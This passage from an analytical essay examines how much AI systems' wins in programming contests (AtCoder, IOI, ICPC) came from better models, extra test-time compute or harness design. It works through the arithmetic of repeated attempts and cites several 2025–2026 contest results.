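"Most" of five problems is at least three, so the problems that were out of reach in January must include at least one of A, B and C, which the system solved quickly in July. That problem became fairly easy within half a year. If OpenAI had only lacked computing power in January, it could presumably have used more, so the remark suggests that the model improved. But Minaiev may have meant only that OpenAI couldn't have solved the problems in seven hours at a reasonable cost, in which case more computing power or a better harness could also explain the change.

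The tests on earlier contests, which the system usually finished in under an hour, are weaker evidence. Those problems and their solutions had been online for some time, so the model may have seen them in training. But the system also quickly solved problem C, which was new, so memory probably wasn't the main reason for its speed.

Even less is public about the 2025 entrant. Edwards compared it to o3 and heise called it specially adapted, but neither described its harness. We therefore have a rough idea of the model in both years, but no compute figure for either, and all we know about the 2026 harness is that it was described as "small".

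GPT-5.6 became public on 9 July 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). The Algorithm final was probably held the same day. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model has a "max" setting, which gives it more time to think, and an "ultra" mode, which runs several agents in parallel. So customers can buy extra test-time compute and some of a harness's functions as part of the product.

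### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 1% per attempt, for example, 300 attempts all fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

| Chance per attempt | 30 attempts | 300 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
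| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |

In this table, making a model ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt has the same effect as giving it ten times as many attempts, so the final score can't show whether OpenAI improved its model or used more computers.

Compute may have determined who won the 2026 Algorithm Division. OpenAI's system solved problem D after about three hours. If its progress depended only on the number of attempts, it would have needed about six hours with half as many computers, and OpenAI would still have won. With a quarter as many, it would have needed about twelve hours, but the contest lasted seven. OpenAI would then probably have finished with 3,300 points, behind tour1st's 4,300. This estimate is rough because luck affects when an attempt succeeds.

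The system also has to identify which of its programs are correct. At a 1% success rate, 300 attempts produce about three correct programs and 297 wrong ones, and picking one at random would be no better than making a single attempt. If tests catch 90% of the wrong programs, about 33 programs remain, three of them correct. Submitting ten of these at random gives about a 68% chance of including a correct one. In the Algorithm Division the system could then submit the other 23, because wrong attempts only add to the penalty.

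*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) measured the effect of compute directly. It used one model, gpt-oss-120b, on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and varied the number of programs generated per subtask from 50 to 5,000. The score rose with the number of programs and reached the gold-medal level at 5,000, within the olympiad's limit of 50 submissions per problem. The best programs in the pool would have scored more than the ones the harness picked, so better selection could have raised the score without generating more programs.

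### Attempts that share a blind spot

The formula assumes that attempts fail independently. But a model might misunderstand half of all problems so badly that it never solves them, and have a 2% chance per attempt on the rest. Its average would still be 1% per attempt, but it would solve only about half of the problems, whether it made 300 attempts at each or three million.

A shared blind spot could be a tempting shortcut that doesn't work, such as letting the cable companies choose their cables one by one in the AGC029F example. If every copy of a model takes that shortcut, all their programs will be wrong. The copies may also agree on the answer, which makes the mistake look more trustworthy.

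Showing that a model can't solve a problem takes many failed runs. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compared harnesses on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and the weaker models failed to solve Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs. The report concludes that the model limits how much a harness can help. That may be right, but a model with a 1% chance of solving the problem on each run would also fail all 18 about 83% of the time. Hundreds of runs might have produced a solution.

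Models can also miss the same errors when they check answers. The system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) officially entered the same olympiad and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Its own checker and a separate jury of models both gave credit to its proofs for Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each proof one point out of seven. More attempts wouldn't have helped much, because the system had already classed those proofs as successful. In a programming contest, the judge rejects a wrong program, so the system at least gets a signal to try again.

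Using more than one model can help. Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Stellar Colosseum*, ran two Gemini models in the same harness on 300 research-level proofs in theoretical computer science. One solved 54% and the other 55%, but 77.3% were solved by at least one of them. If their failures had been independent, that figure would have been about 79%, so the two models failed on the same proofs only slightly more often than expected by chance.

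### Why extra attempts gain less on open-ended problems

One correct program among thousands earns all the points on an exact problem, but on an open-ended problem, another attempt helps only if it beats the best one so far. That becomes less likely as the best one improves.

Suppose the number of commands that a model's programs need for a puzzle like the robots and walls follows a bell curve with a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of 10 programs would typically need about 369 commands, the best of 100 about 350, the best of 1,000 about 335 and the best of 10,000 about 323. Going from 10 programs to 100 saves 19 commands, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 saves 12 and takes a hundred times as many additional programs.

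If a human finalist has a better design that needs only 250 commands, the model would need about 30 trillion attempts to match it by luck. It would do much better to revise its best program repeatedly, because each improvement moves the whole bell curve. On ALE-Bench, revisions nearly doubled o4-mini's performance. The wide margin in the 2026 Heuristic final is therefore hard to explain by independent attempts alone. OpenAI's agent must have either started with much better ideas than the 2025 model or been much better at building on its own work.

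### How much a harness can add

A small harness can still make a big difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts models into unfamiliar games. Its official harness discarded a model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages instead. The score of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, then rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while the model wrote only a sixth as much text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The gain came from the harness, since the model was the same and used less compute. Memory of this kind would also help a system that spends hours on one AtCoder problem.

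Most harness results are harder to interpret because a harness usually runs the model more often. Lin and colleagues raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on their proofs from 30.3% to 54.0%, but their harness generated and criticised many candidates for each proof, so part of the gain comes from compute. Their programming test is easier to interpret. The system solved 213 of 222 problems from the contest site Codeforces when it couldn't run its code, and 218 when it could compile and test its programs before submitting them.

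Strong models may benefit less from a change of agent. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report*, switching from the developer's own coding agent to AutoFyn added 11.3 points out of 42 for the open model GLM 5.2, but only 2.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem with both agents.

OpenAI has had a similar experience. For the 2024 IOI, it gave a model called o1-ioi a complicated, hand-designed strategy for choosing among its programs. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which Minaiev co-wrote, reports that o3 later did better on the same six problems with a much simpler approach. o3 had learned some of the earlier system's techniques in training, such as writing a slow but reliable program to check the fast one. It also had more recent training data, so the comparison isn't perfect.

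### What the other contests add

Three major results came between the two AtCoder finals, and a fourth came a month after the second.

| Contest | AI entrant | Time | Result | Published compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, summer 2025 | OpenAI | Two five-hour days | Sixth against 330 people | None |
| ICPC World Finals, 4 September 2025 | OpenAI | Five hours | 12 of 12 problems; best human team 11 | None |
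| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, 14 December 2025 | Sakana AI | Four hours | First among 804 people | About $1,300 |
| IOI, August 2026 | NVIDIA (unofficial) | Two five-hour days | 535.4 points out of 600; best human 498.27 | Up to 760 GPUs |

At the 2025 IOI, OpenAI used a simpler harness than the year before and rose from the 49th to the 98th percentile, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). Several general-purpose models, chiefly the one that had just reached gold-medal level at the IMO, wrote the programs, and another model and a basic rule picked the best ones. Since the harness was simpler, the improvement must have come from a better model, more compute or both. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown suggested that by the next year the model itself might beat any harness the team could devise.

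The system that solved every problem at the ICPC World Finals had "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever", according to an OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025). GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit, a job that a harness often does. The system could run code but had no internet access. Its first submission was correct on every problem but the hardest, so it didn't win by submitting many programs, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many it wrote and discarded first.

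A later result suggests that ICPC problems may not need much compute, and that a good model is most of what they require. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) tested ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro on five ICPC contests from late 2025, including the World Finals. With eight separate attempts per problem, no tools and no chance to revise, it solved 73% of the problems and reached gold-medal level in all five contests. The problems were already public when the model was tested.

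Sakana AI's win in the heuristic contest is the best evidence that the harness and compute help explain the improvement, because the company used models that anyone could buy. Its agent submitted nothing for two hours, took first place with its first submission, lost it to the human contestant yosupo and regained it half an hour later. Sakana AI thinks a mechanism for drawing lessons from earlier attempts was important, but says it doesn't yet know which parts of the design mattered most.

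Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models. He thought people were still better at building a good first plan for it, and attributed the agent's win to its huge number of trials. The agent was also less consistent than its win suggests. This was its first victory, and its results over all its contests were equivalent to 66th place among active AtCoder users.

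NVIDIA's experiments come closest to separating the three causes. Ginsburg breaks down how the smaller of NVIDIA's two models rose from 130 to 468 points on the 2025 olympiad. Training on worked solutions added 150 points, and further training with rewards for correct programs added 11. Writing 200 programs per problem and submitting ten added 70. The rest came from four more rounds, which gave the model the scores of earlier submissions.

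The larger model scored 344 after one round, less than the smaller one, but it made better use of the feedback and reached 502 after five. The effects of model and harness therefore don't just add up, and we can't always tell how many points came from each.

For the live 2026 run, NVIDIA stored its model's numbers less precisely so that it could run the model more often. This reduced the model's single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%, but each chip could produce text 3.7 times as fast. The system then beat Xu Qiwen of China, whose 498.27 points were the best among nearly 400 contestants, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

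The olympiad's organisers didn't supervise NVIDIA's run. NVIDIA kept to the contestants' time and submission limits, but Ginsburg says the resources were not equal. Five later runs with the standard version of the system scored between 495.0 and 545.8 and averaged 521.7, so the special preparations for the live run may have added little. At least one of the five runs scored below Xu.

### Was the progress sudden?

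Harder problems at AtCoder probably explain part of OpenAI's apparent jump between July 2025, when it stayed out of the Algorithm final, and the ICPC less than two months later, when it solved every problem. The best human team solved 11 of 12 problems at the ICPC, while the best human in the 2026 Algorithm final solved three of five. A commenter on jonathanirvings's Codeforces blog thought that ICPC problems probably have an "AI-friendly" flavour.

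Minaiev's account fits this. If OpenAI could not have solved most of the 2026 AtCoder problems in January, its perfect ICPC score four months earlier didn't mean it was ready to win the Algorithm Division.

Steady progress can also look sudden when a contest gives no partial credit. Suppose, as in the table of repeated attempts, that a system makes 300 attempts at a problem, and its chance of success per attempt rises tenfold every six months, from 0.01% to 0.1% to 1%. Its chance of solving the problem rises from 3% to 26% to 95%. It would hardly seem to improve for the first six months, but after a year it would solve almost every problem of that difficulty.

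Progress in open-ended contests came in smaller steps. AI systems placed 21st in an ordinary AtCoder heuristic contest in May 2025, second in the world final that July, first in an ordinary contest in December, and first in the world final by a wide margin in July 2026. Different companies built these systems and the opponents varied, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, they look more like steady, very fast progress than a single breakthrough, and the same may have been true of the exact problems.

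### Falling costs and public models

Within a year, models needed far fewer attempts to reach a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems. In October 2025, gpt-oss-120b needed 5,000 programs for each subtask. In September 2026, Ginsburg reported a gold-level score from a model about a quarter of the size, with 1,000 programs for each whole problem. The number of programs fell at least fivefold, and by more on any problem with several subtasks. The amount of computation may not have fallen in the same proportion, since a model can write more or less text for each program.

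Nobody seems to have published a test of public models on the five 2026 Algorithm problems. Indirect evidence suggests the best ones could now solve A, B and C, and perhaps D and E with enough attempts. Lin and colleagues' system, which used a public model that is no longer the newest, missed only four of 222 Codeforces problems. Of those 222, 26 had an estimated difficulty of 3400 or more, which is above the level of almost every human contestant, so the system solved at least 22 of the 26. GPT-6 Astra, which came out after GPT-5.6, has full marks on Vals AI's set of olympiad problems.

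GPT-5.6 would be the best model to test. OpenAI announced it on 26 June, before the finals, so the original version can't have memorised the problems, whereas newer models may have seen solutions. Running it once on each problem and then 100 times would show how much compute matters. Comparing it with o3 in the same harness with the same budget would show how much the model improved.
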